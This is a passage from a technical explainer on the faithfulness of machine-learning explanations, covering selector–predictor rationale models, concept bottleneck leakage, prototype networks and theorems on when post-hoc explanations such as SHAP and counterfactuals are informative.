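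The code doesn't need punctuation either. The selector could pass on the first word of a negative review and the last word of a positive one, whatever those words were. There are 100 ways to select a single word from a 100-word text, and the networks need only two of them to transmit the answer.

Liu and colleagues describe how this can start by accident. Early in training, the selector may happen to pick full stops slightly more often from positive reviews, although full stops are equally common in positive and negative ones. The predictor then learns to treat full stops as a sign of a positive review, relying on a correlation that the selector created. Selecting full stops from positive reviews now improves accuracy, so training makes the selector do it more.

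### Codes that researchers found

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gave the full stop and comma as an example of a code the networks could use to signal the answer, then looked for real cases. Yu and colleagues trained the 2016 design on what beer reviewers wrote about appearance, and allowed it to select only a few short pieces of text. It tended to select colour words. For one positive review, it displayed "dark-brown/black color" and left out the "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Since most reviewers begin with the colour, Yu and colleagues think the networks had assigned some colours to each answer. The design was also less accurate than a network that read the full text, at 76.4% against 82.3%.

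A second experiment, by Yu and colleagues, gives clearer evidence. Their selector first predicts the answer from the full text, then uses that prediction to choose which words to display. The selected words gave 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the full text. A separate network trained on the words the selector left out reached 85.8%, while the words left out by a random selection of similar length gave 83.1%. So although the displayed words nearly matched the full text's accuracy, the selector left out more evidence than a random selection did.

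Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an even more extreme case with images. They used L2X, which also trains a selector and a predictor together, to identify handwritten digits, with the selector revealing only one of the 784 pixels to the predictor. It was right 96.0% of the time. Since no single pixel contains that much information about a digit, the information comes from the pixel's position. The selector identifies the digit and reveals a pixel that stands for it, which takes only ten different pixels for the ten digits.

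To expose the code, they trained an independent evaluator, EVAL-X, on randomly chosen pixels. Because the choice didn't depend on the digit, EVAL-X could learn to predict the digit from the pixels' values but not from which pixels were chosen. Given L2X's pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the task was to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's own predictor scored 75.0% and EVAL-X scored 54.0%. An earlier test, which trains a fresh predictor on the selected pixels, can miss the problem because that predictor may also learn the code.

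Jethani and colleagues describe another omission, in which the selector doesn't encode the answer. For example, a model that estimates the risk of death for patients with chest pain might use a heart scan if a blood test for heart damage is abnormal, and a chest X-ray otherwise. The selector can read the blood test and pass on only the relevant image, without displaying the test. The predictor can then infer the test result from which image it receives. The displayed image is real evidence, but the reader doesn't learn that the blood test determined which image the model used.

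In an example from Liu and colleagues, the 2016 design labelled a beer's appearance positive and displayed only a full stop as evidence. They say they picked this example for effect, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They also had a selector choose a tenth of each review without regard to the answer, and trained a predictor on these fragments. It was right about 95% of the time on the training reviews. A predictor trained on complete reviews was right only about 58% of the time on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The 95% accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, and much of it was probably memorisation. But during training, a selector gets its feedback from a predictor like the first one.

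### Repairs

Yu and colleagues added a third network to predict the answer from the unselected words, and trained the selector to make it fail. The selector is now penalized if it passes on a full stop and leaves "thick, lasting head" behind. In the second experiment, accuracy using only the leftover words fell from 85.8% to 73.6% with this change, while the main accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. The leftover words were still quite predictive, and Liu and colleagues report that such repairs sometimes fail.

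Jethani and colleagues trained the predictor only on random selections, so it could never learn what the selector's choices stood for. On the digits, their version scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the independent evaluator. A network that saw every pixel scored 97.8%, so making the display honest reduced accuracy somewhat. In artificial data with a feature that had the same role as the blood test, their version always displayed that feature, while L2X did so in 24% to 62% of cases. Two radiologists who compared four methods on 50 chest X-rays almost always ranked the displays from Jethani and colleagues' method first.

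Liu and colleagues try to fix this by training an attacker, a network that searches each text for words that push the predictor towards the wrong answer. If a full stop alone can make the predictor label a negative review positive, the attacker will find it, and further training then teaches the predictor to treat such words as uninformative. They report better results than other recent methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets. Researchers are still working on the basic design, but few of them would now say that selecting words guarantees an explanation.

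### The same fault in graph networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Like the text models, self-explaining graph networks use an extractor to pick out part of the graph and a classifier to make a prediction from that part. Their designers have proposed them for health forecasting and drug discovery, where a scientist might take the highlighted atoms as a clue.

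In *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) construct a simple case. The task is to say whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and every graph also contains one green node and one violet node. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then highlight the violet node if blue outnumbers red and the green node if it doesn't. The classifier reads the highlighted node's colour and is always right. They prove that, in five published designs, a solution like this can achieve the best possible accuracy whenever every graph contains one such constant node for each answer. The proof assumes that the extractor marks each node as either relevant or irrelevant, with no intermediate scores.

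They then trained three designs to display explanations chosen in advance, such as punctuation for sentences and background pixels for digits. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of ordinary training. The method requires control of the training, so a company that builds a model could use it to hide the model's reliance on a protected attribute such as race.

Ordinary training produced similar explanations when the researchers pushed for very short ones. One design classified digits with 86.8% accuracy while highlighting the background, and another classified the sentiment of sentences with 82.5% accuracy while highlighting punctuation and words like "the". A third design highlighted the digits themselves, but on sentences it highlighted every word, so readers couldn't tell which words mattered. The theorem proves only that bad solutions exist, and developers have no reliable way to control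 whether training will produce a good or a bad one.

Image classifiers that work through named concepts can have the same fault as text and graph models, since they can pass hidden information along with the concepts.

### Testing a claim to be self-explaining

Jacovi and Goldberg used attention as their example when they asked for self-explaining models to face the same tests as post-hoc methods. They rule out asking people whether the highlighted words look right, or comparing them with words that people marked, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Such a test would catch the full stop, but it would also reject a true report that a model relies on punctuation. Worse, it would accept false explanations made of sensible words. Azzolin and colleagues trained networks that displayed nearly the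 same evidence as people had marked while also relying on attributes they didn't display. The radiologists' rankings have this limit too, since they show that the displays contained enough to make a diagnosis, but not what the network used.

The experiments above suggest better checks. Applied to the classifier that passes on a full stop or a comma, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, they would give these results:

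| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Give the displayed words to a predictor trained on random selections | About 50% right, because punctuation says nothing about the beer |
| Train a new predictor on the words left out | Nearly as accurate as with the full text |
| Keep the displayed words, change the others and run the whole model again | The prediction changes |

The last check has to rerun the whole model, including the selector. If a tester sends the same full stop straight to the predictor, the prediction can't change, so even a bad explanation passes. The design seems to offer a guarantee only when the predictor is considered alone.

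No single check is enough. A predictor trained on random selections shows whether the displayed words are evidence for the answer, but the model may have used other words. Informative leftover words don't always indicate a fault in the explanation. If a reviewer writes "awful" twice and the model displays it once, the other "awful" still reveals the answer. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) distinguishes the smallest part of a graph that determines the answer from the full set of causes, and notes that an explanation showing the former can score zero for faithfulness.

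Azzolin and colleagues turned the last check into a test called EST, which keeps the highlighted part of a graph, removes other parts in many combinations and looks for any change in the prediction. Older tests make only one kind of change, so they can miss a false explanation. In the red and blue example, suppose red wins and the model highlights the green node. If a tester deletes everything except the green node, no red or blue nodes remain. The extractor treats this as a tie and highlights green again, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation passes. Deleting only red nodes until blue is ahead would show that the explanation is false.

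They also ran the tests on the false explanations they had planted. With up to fifty altered versions of each graph, EST rejected 94% to 100% of the false explanations for molecules and digits, but only 48% to 62% for sentences and coloured nodes. One older test rejected almost none for the coloured nodes. EST also rejects some true explanations, because an altered graph may be so unlike the training data that the prediction changes for that reason alone. And it can't detect padding, so a model that highlights the entire sentence always passes.

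Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can do well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another. A developer who calls a model self-explaining should therefore name the test, report how many planted falsehoods it caught, and give separate results for different kinds of input. Jacovi and Goldberg want separate results because an explanation may be faithful enough for film reviews but not for medical notes. A post-hoc list of important words can go through the same checks, and the design of attention or of a selector does not guarantee a better result.

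## Image classifiers built on named concepts or prototypes

A single pixel means too little to be an entry in a points table, so self-explaining image classifiers first use a neural network to turn the pixels into numbers that each represent something people can name or look at. A simple final step then computes the label from those numbers. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the numbers are scores for named properties, such as "blue wing". In a *prototype network*, they measure how similar parts of the photograph are to parts of training photographs.

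### From pixels to concepts to a label

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the concept design on two tasks. The first was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The second was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space.

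A large image network outputs one score per concept. The final step sees only these scores and outputs the label. For birds it is just a weighted sum for each species. Someone has to label the training images with their concepts as well as their answers, and training then minimises

total loss = label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The label loss is high when the final answer is wrong, and the concept losses are high when the scores disagree with the concept labels. In *joint* training, the model learns from both at once, and the researcher chooses λ, the weight on the concept losses. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no effect on training and the model is an ordinary network. In *independent* training, researchers train the two parts separately, and the final step learns from the true concepts.

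The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. The jointly trained bird model mislabelled 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and 24.0% for the independently trained model. The joint model got only 3.1% of the concepts wrong. On the X-rays, its typical error was 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary network. The concepts also helped when Koh and colleagues gave each species its own kind of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The joint model mislabelled 48.2% of the birds in that test, and the ordinary network mislabelled 62.7%.

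### Correcting a concept

The main advantage of this design is that a person can correct a wrong concept and so change the answer, whereas editing lender B's list of attributions would not change the lender's decision. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct the bone spur score, and the final step recomputes the grade. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

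Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the concepts from an ordinary network after training by fitting simple formulas to its internal numbers. The formulas got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, about three times the error rate of the bottleneck models. Even an accurate formula wouldn't show whether the network uses the concept, or how to change that concept without changing others.

These corrections were simulations that copied in the recorded concept labels, so they don't show how well a radiologist would do with the model. The bird model needed corrections to several groups of concepts before it improved much, and the simulation assumed that experts always identify wing colour correctly. An X-ray model trained with λ at 0.01 instead of 1 made slightly larger errors when given the true concepts, which suggests that its concept scores may not mean what their names imply.

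### What a concept score can carry

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a classifier has to tell indigo buntings from blue jays using only the concept "blue wing". Both birds have blue wings, so a yes-or-no answer couldn't distinguish them. But training also rewards correct labels, and the image network learns to give buntings 0.94 and jays 0.91. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept accuracy is perfect. The final step computes 100 × score − 92.5 and predicts a bunting if the result is positive.

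| Bird | Score for "blue wing" | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 0.94 | +1.5 | indigo bunting |
| Blue jay | 0.91 | −1.5 | blue jay |
| The same jay, after an expert enters 1 | 1.00 | +7.5 | indigo bunting |

The explanation "blue wing: 94 points" is arithmetically exact, and the score does determine the answer. But the name is misleading because the score also contains information about the bird's species, a problem researchers call *concept leakage*. It is similar to the text selector that passed on a full stop to signal a positive review, except that here the extra information is in the score's decimals. As the last row shows, leakage can turn a correct answer into a wrong one when an expert truthfully confirms that the jay's wing is blue.

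### Concepts that predict too well

If a score contains only information about its concept, it shouldn't predict the label much better than the concept's true value does. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training models on the knee X-rays with one concept each. Predicting the grade from a concept's true value gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so their scores must have contained other information about the grade. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as predictions from the true values.

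Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to see which pixels affected each bird concept. For "wing pattern" the maps highlighted the whole bird, even after independent training. They warn that saliency methods may not suit these models, but the result is also to be expected because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels in training. A network that recognises a species by its head can therefore output the right wing pattern without using the wing.

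Keeping the label out of the image network's training doesn't prevent leakage either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer was always no. They then trained a final step to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%. The scores reflect how much each digit looks like a 4 or a 5, which helps identify the digit.

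So a concept score that predicts well isn't evidence that the concept matters. In Mahinpei and colleagues' example, a score for "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease very well even if tremors and the disease were only weakly related in the data. A doctor who read the weight on that score as a medical finding would make the same mistake as one who believed asthma protects against pneumonia.

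The obvious fix is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the final step. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the labels, and reports high accuracy with unrounded scores but accuracy near 50%, as expected, after rounding. Rounding limits each score to a yes or no, but it doesn't make the concepts meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could reveal a surprising amount about a simple image.

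The problem grows with the number of concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves, for unrounded scores, that if an image network's internal numbers separate the classes, enough random concepts will almost certainly preserve the separation. High accuracy with a long list of concepts therefore doesn't show that the concepts are good. The paper's remedy is to spread the concepts over a tree of smaller decisions, so that each decision can use only a few.

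### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a score for how much a concept leaks about the label:

leakage = (I(score, label) − I(true concept, label)) / H(label)

Here I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, H measures how uncertain the label is initially, and negative results count as zero. If buntings and jays are equally common, the true answer to "blue wing" reveals nothing about the species but the model's score identifies it exactly, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A companion measure does the same for what concepts reveal about each other.

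Leakage can be completely undetectable from accuracy alone. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial images of shapes, differing only in λ, and both got essentially every concept and label right. When they replaced the models' concept scores with the true concepts, one model matched the accuracy of a final step trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. Across eight datasets, models with more leakage about the label tended to lose more accuracy in this test, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

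However, a low leakage score doesn't show that a model's answer depends on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one of them, because it predicted the label from the image and its concept scores had little to do with the answer. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage without estimating information. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carried no information about the image or the answer, and retrained the models. A model that still predicts well must be using information other than the concept labels. Their own design showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one, while an older design leaked strongly.

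### Closing the leak or living with it

A concept loss rewards a score for containing information about its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds that penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the training pulls the network's internal number towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, whatever else is in the image. A bunting and a jay should then both get 3 for "blue wing". The method also adds random noise to the number, which would hide a difference as small as the one between 0.94 and 0.91.

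The penalty shows how much of the accuracy had come from leakage. On one dataset, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. An ordinary bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, while the version with the strictest penalty was right 24.9% of the time. In bird classification, with only some of the attributes used as concepts, the penalty lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%, while the concept scores stayed almost as accurate as before.

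Training is more likely to cause leakage when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade, which is how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list, so signs of spread may end up in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread.

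*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion about incomplete concept lists. It argues that real lists nearly always leave something out, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use, and it is better to give the extra information a separate place in the model. One such model had 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. Training penalized wrong labels when all 22 concepts had their true values. The model identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for a leak-free model with the same concepts, and it still improved when the concepts were corrected. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were also among the leak-free model's five largest.

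This is a good argument for the model's usefulness but a weaker one for its explanations, although unnamed numbers are at least less misleading than a misnamed score. Even when the five largest weights are on named concepts, hundreds of smaller ones can together decide the prediction, and most of the extra 26 percentage points probably come from information that the 22 concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions either. But such a model's predictions depend only on its concepts, so a reader can trace every one, even though the model may often misidentify the bird.

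Corrections are also less safe than they looked, because even a true one can make the model worse. People who use these models will rarely check every concept, so the effect of the first few corrections matters most. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird models with 50 concepts and the same penalty. Correcting all 50 helped on average. But when they made the corrections one at a time in random orders, 91.2% of the orders passed through a stage where the average loss was higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that makes the model worse reduced this to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The harm was small on average even before this change, and the new penalty removed most of it. Still, a hospital would want to know about the risk and test for it with the few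 concepts that its doctors actually check.

### This part looks like that part

Naming concepts takes a lot of labelling, and some visual features have no name. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, avoid both problems by comparing a photograph with pieces of other photographs. Rudin, who recommends such networks for images, was one of the researchers. The network classifies a bird in four steps:

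1. An image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each region.
2. The model compares every vector with its stored prototypes, ten for each species. After learning the prototypes, training replaces each one with the nearest vector from a real training photograph of that species, so a person can look at the piece it came from.
3. For each prototype, the model keeps the similarity of the closest region.
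4. A weighted sum of the similarities gives each species its score.

If d is the distance between two vectors, their similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the bird's head scored 3.954 against the prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against that of a Brewer's sparrow. Ignoring ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of similar networks without prototypes. They stress that the comparisons are part of the calculation, whereas a saliency map comes afterwards, and that the model shows what a region resembles as well as where it is.

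*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey, gives three reasons why researchers consider the design inherently interpretable: the final step is a simple linear model, the decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the architecture, but the third doesn't, because the image network determines what counts as similar, and the prototypes don't show whether two heads match in colour, shape or something else. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds another method to explain the prototypes.

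### A head on a stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether image parts that the network treats as similar also look similar to people. They took photographs in which the network correctly matched a bird's head to the prototype of a head, and changed pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which people can't see. The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score, and still named the species correctly.

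Someone had to design that noise, and Hoffmann and colleagues don't find its effect very surprising. In their other experiment, which is closer to ordinary use, they saved the training photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEGs, as might happen when a dataset combines several sources. For birds of those species, the network's matches were strong in compressed test photographs but much weaker in uncompressed copies that look almost the same to a person. The network had partly been relying on traces of compression, but its explanations displayed heads and wings and gave no sign of this.

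A bird-watcher might notice when a classifier matches a head to a stomach, but few people could spot a similar error in a medical scan. Scans also carry traces of the particular hospital machines that produced them. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution with prototypes rather than rejecting them, and report that training on altered images makes the matches more robust but somewhat reduces accuracy.

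The explanations may not help people catch errors even when nobody has tampered with the images. *HIVE* (2021) tested four methods with nearly 1,000 participants, including Chen and colleagues' network, a related design called ProtoTree, and GradCAM, a post-hoc method that produces heat maps. The explanations led people to trust predictions even when they were wrong, and weren't distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The explanations may still have been faithful, because a prototype network always displays its closest matches, and the closest matches for the wrong species may look convincing too.

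### A readable last step

Like attention, both designs put an understandable calculation on top of an opaque network. Madsen and colleagues give another example, neural modular networks, which answer a question by assembling a short program such as "find, then filter, then take the largest number". People can read the program, but each instruction is a black box that may not do what its name suggests.

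Lender A's points table doesn't have this weakness. Its income row uses a figure that the applicant supplied and the lender can check, so the model can't affect what "income" means. A concept bottleneck model produces the inputs to its own final step, and training can change what those inputs mean as long as the labels are correct. Even if the readable part is no more complicated than the points table, it gives less assurance that its inputs mean what their names say.

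Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a method as intrinsic if changing its interpretable components directly changes the output. Their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also covers concept bottlenecks for text. Lender C's sentence about high debt fails this test because it has no effect on the score. The misnamed "blue wing" score passes, since changing it from 0.91 to 1 changes the prediction from a jay to a bunting. The test shows that a component affects the prediction, but not that its name is correct. Margeloiu and colleagues had to use post-hoc saliency maps to find out what information the underlying network had put into the concepts.

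## When an explanation added afterwards tells you something

A post-hoc explanation of a single prediction can be exactly true, even when no simple surrogate can match the black box on every input. A fair test is to assume such an explanation is true and ask what anyone can learn from it.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, did this for four common kinds of explanation. They assumed that nobody is cheating and that the software computes every explanation exactly. They conjectured that such explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple, and proved a version of this for tabular data.

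### The definition

The definition starts from what the reader already knows about the model. Call this F, the set of all functions the model might be, such as all decision trees. The model gives some prediction for an applicant, and the reader then receives an explanation. This gives two smaller sets:

F_predict = every function in F that makes the same prediction for this applicant

F_explain = every function in F_predict for which the explanation would also be correct

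If the two sets are identical, the explanation is *trivial*. Lender D's printout gave no reason beyond the cut-off, so it is trivial for anyone who already has the estimate. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that only repeats the prediction, which is trivial for everyone.

An explanation can rule out a few functions and still be uninformative. A decision tree gives the same score to everyone in the same leaf, so its slope at almost any applicant is zero. Learning that the slope is zero rules out trees that split exactly at this applicant's income or debt. But moving the split very slightly in any of those trees produces one that isn't ruled out and makes the same predictions for everyone else in the data.

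The definition therefore looks at predictions for other people. Take a random sample S of other cases. The explanation is *informative* if, with a probability above zero,

F_predict allows some set of predictions on S that F_explain does not allow

A method is informative for F if this holds for every function in F and almost every applicant, once the sample is large enough. This is a weak requirement, because the method only has to rule out some behaviour in a tiny region around the applicant, so failing it is a serious problem. Passing may mean very little, and Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient.

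### A slope, with and without a limit on curvature

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score above 0, and an applicant scores 0.3. The explanation is the slope of the score with respect to debt, which is −4 for every extra £10,000 with everything else held fixed. The applicant wants to know whether the lender would still approve the loan if they borrowed another £1,000 elsewhere. If the slope stays constant, the new score would be 0.3 − 4 × 0.1 = −0.1, so the lender would refuse.

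Whether the score follows a straight line depends on its curvature. Suppose the lender guarantees a curvature of at most 2, which means that the slope changes by at most 2 for every £10,000. Over £1,000 it can only vary between −4.2 and −3.8, and the score can differ from the straight line by at most

½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01

The new score must therefore lie between −0.11 and −0.09, so the applicant can be sure that the extra debt would lead to a refusal.

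Without any such limit, every score is possible at £1,000 of extra debt. The score could fall at a slope of −4 for the first penny and then rise sharply, and the explanation would still be true. A limit on steepness doesn't solve the problem either. The table shows the possible scores at £1,000 if the slope can never be steeper than 10, up or down.

| | Slope at the applicant unknown | Slope at the applicant is −4 |
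|---|---|---|
| No limit on curvature | −0.7 to 1.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Curvature at most 2 | −0.7 to 1.3 | −0.11 to −0.09 |

The slope and the curvature limit are useful here only together. Even then, they predict the score less precisely for larger changes, because the margin of error grows with the square of the change. At £40,000 of extra debt, the score could be on either side of 0.

### Results for four methods

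Günther and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds for gradients (the slopes for all features at once), SHAP, counterfactuals and *anchors*. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above £40,000 and debt below £10,000", given along with its precision. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same label as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
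|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even with limited slopes | functions with limited slopes and curvature |
| SHAP | trees of any depth, and additive models built from them | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | | trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | trees of any depth, and all continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
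| The nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth, and all continuous functions |

An anchor with 95% precision can be uninformative. With a deep enough tree, the exceptions can fall anywhere, so any particular handful of other applicants might all be among the 5%. At 100% precision, the rule determines the outcome for everyone who satisfies it.

Lender B's counterfactual was that the network would approve the loan if the applicant had £6,000 less debt. On its own, this applies only to a reduction of exactly £6,000, so the network might still refuse an applicant who paid off £6,100. If the lender could prove that this was the smallest change of any kind that leads to approval, the applicant would also learn that no smaller change would work. Software usually searches for a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest, so people rarely get this guarantee.

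A limit on steepness is more useful here than it was for the slope. Suppose the lender also reports that the counterfactual scores 0.2 above the cut-off, and that the score can't change by more than 10 for every £10,000 of debt. Then every debt within £200 of the suggested amount must also lead to approval.

Limiting a tree's depth can make an explanation informative because it limits the number of leaves. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so it can give at most eight different scores. If the reader knows only the applicant's prediction, seven other cases could each have a score of their own. A counterfactual takes up a second leaf, so only six more cases could each have their own. The counterfactual therefore counts as informative, though few applicants would care about the difference.

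For the functions in the middle column, one explanation is uninformative, and Günther and colleagues proved that any finite number of explanations is too (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). They consider only what a reader can conclude with certainty, and leave very probable conclusions to later work.

### Self-explaining or merely well-behaved

According to these results, a true explanation becomes informative when the model is simple, meaning that there is a limit on how quickly or how often its output can change. This is not an argument for self-explaining models, because they need not be simple in this sense and other models can be.

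An additive model whose curves are deep trees is self-explaining in the usual sense. Each SHAP attribution is the exact height of one curve at the applicant's value, measured from that curve's average. Yet SHAP is uninformative for such models, because it shows only one point on each curve, and the curve could jump anywhere else. In contrast, a neural network with limited slopes and curvature is a black box, but its gradient is informative.

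The complete set of curves is a better explanation of the additive model. Anyone who has the curves can calculate every prediction, so F_explain shrinks to a single function. The result about SHAP doesn't affect this advantage of self-explaining models. But the advantage applies only when the readable part is the whole model and the reader, unlike lender E's loan officers, can understand all of it.

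Designs that put a readable step on top of a neural network don't get this benefit. A tight limit on how much tiny pixel changes can affect the similarity scores would have stopped the prototype network from matching a bird's head to a stomach, without changing its prototypes.

The theorems give a reason to prefer well-behaved models, but they give a reason to prefer self-explaining ones only when those are also well-behaved or when people can see and use the whole model. A tester can't establish good behaviour by trying inputs, because the score could always spike between two of them. The developer has to guarantee a limit on such spikes through the model's design and then tell the people who receive the explanations. Günther and colleagues recommend including this kind of information in explanations. They also note that people often find gradients easier to read in image networks trained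 to resist small changes, though the theorems don't yet cover images.

### Rebuilding a model's predictions from its explanations

A theorem about every possible deep tree may be too pessimistic about the trees that people actually train. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested real models by trying to rebuild their predictions from explanations alone. For SHAP, the method works like this:

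1. Compute the attributions for a set of training cases.
2. For each feature, sort the cases by its value into 20 groups, average the attributions in each group, and join the averages into a curve.
3. For a new case, read one number off each curve and add them up, plus a constant.

Only the constant is fitted to the model's predictions, so a good result can't be due merely to a learning algorithm filling the gaps. The same was done with LIME and with two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the model's average prediction as one feature changes. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the changes in the prediction over many short intervals of the feature.

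They used 13 public datasets of 270 to 8,192 rows each, on subjects such as diabetes, heart disease, spam, wine quality, house prices and concrete strength. They trained four kinds of black box on each dataset: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines.

Selbæk and Hammer first compared the predictions rebuilt from the explanations with the black box's own predictions for new cases, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. SHAP scored 0.80, ALE 0.71, PDP 0.70 and LIME 0.54. When they shuffled the values along each curve, SHAP's score fell to −0.42, so the rebuilt predictions depended on what was in the explanations.

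They also used AUC to compare the rebuilt predictions with what really happened. Each figure is an average over the four kinds of black box and over the eight of the 13 datasets that have yes-or-no outcomes, which AUC requires.

| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Built from PDP | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |
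| Built from ALE | 0.870 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view. They argue that an organisation can keep the more accurate black box, and that its explanations will convey nearly as much about the task as an additive model would.

The black box beats the additive model because it uses interactions, such as a symptom that matters only in older patients. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that a predictor made by adding up curves can't include any of these. The explanations therefore cover roughly what an additive model could have done anyway, and miss the reason for keeping the black box. The score of 0.80 is consistent with this, since it means the explanations miss about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions. The additive model in the comparison also had no terms for pairs of features. Adding them, as Caruana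 and colleagues did in their pneumonia model, might close some of the gap with the black box while keeping the model readable.

Still, SHAP curves described random forests and boosted trees quite well on average, even though SHAP is uninformative for trees of any depth under the theorems. These findings are compatible because averaging within groups assumes that a model treats similar cases similarly, which these models mostly did, though nothing guaranteed it. A developer who wants to know what generally drives a model can accept the lack of a guarantee, but the curves are less useful to an applicant who needs to know what would happen in their own case.

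The average also hides some bad failures. Selbæk and Hammer left out another dataset because PDP's reconstruction of one support vector machine was far worse than always guessing the mean. They acknowledge that this removed a clear example of the failure their theory predicts when features depend on one another.

The paper adds a caveat about its score: "An explanation can be informative without being comprehensible". A method that spread its information across forty features would score well but be useless to a practitioner.

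### Reading a direction from an attribution

A refused applicant who sees that income has a positive attribution will probably conclude that more income would raise the score, and that a feature with an attribution of zero doesn't matter. Neither follows. With only one feature, its SHAP attribution is simply

attribution = this applicant's score − the average score

If the applicant's score happens to equal the average, the attribution is zero, however steeply the score rises or falls at that point.

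Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. It covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and an average or baseline output, and which treats each feature separately when the model does. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. If the model could be any of a rich class of functions, including ordinary neural networks, then

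(worst-case chance of being right when it raises the output) + (worst-case chance of being right when it lowers it) ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

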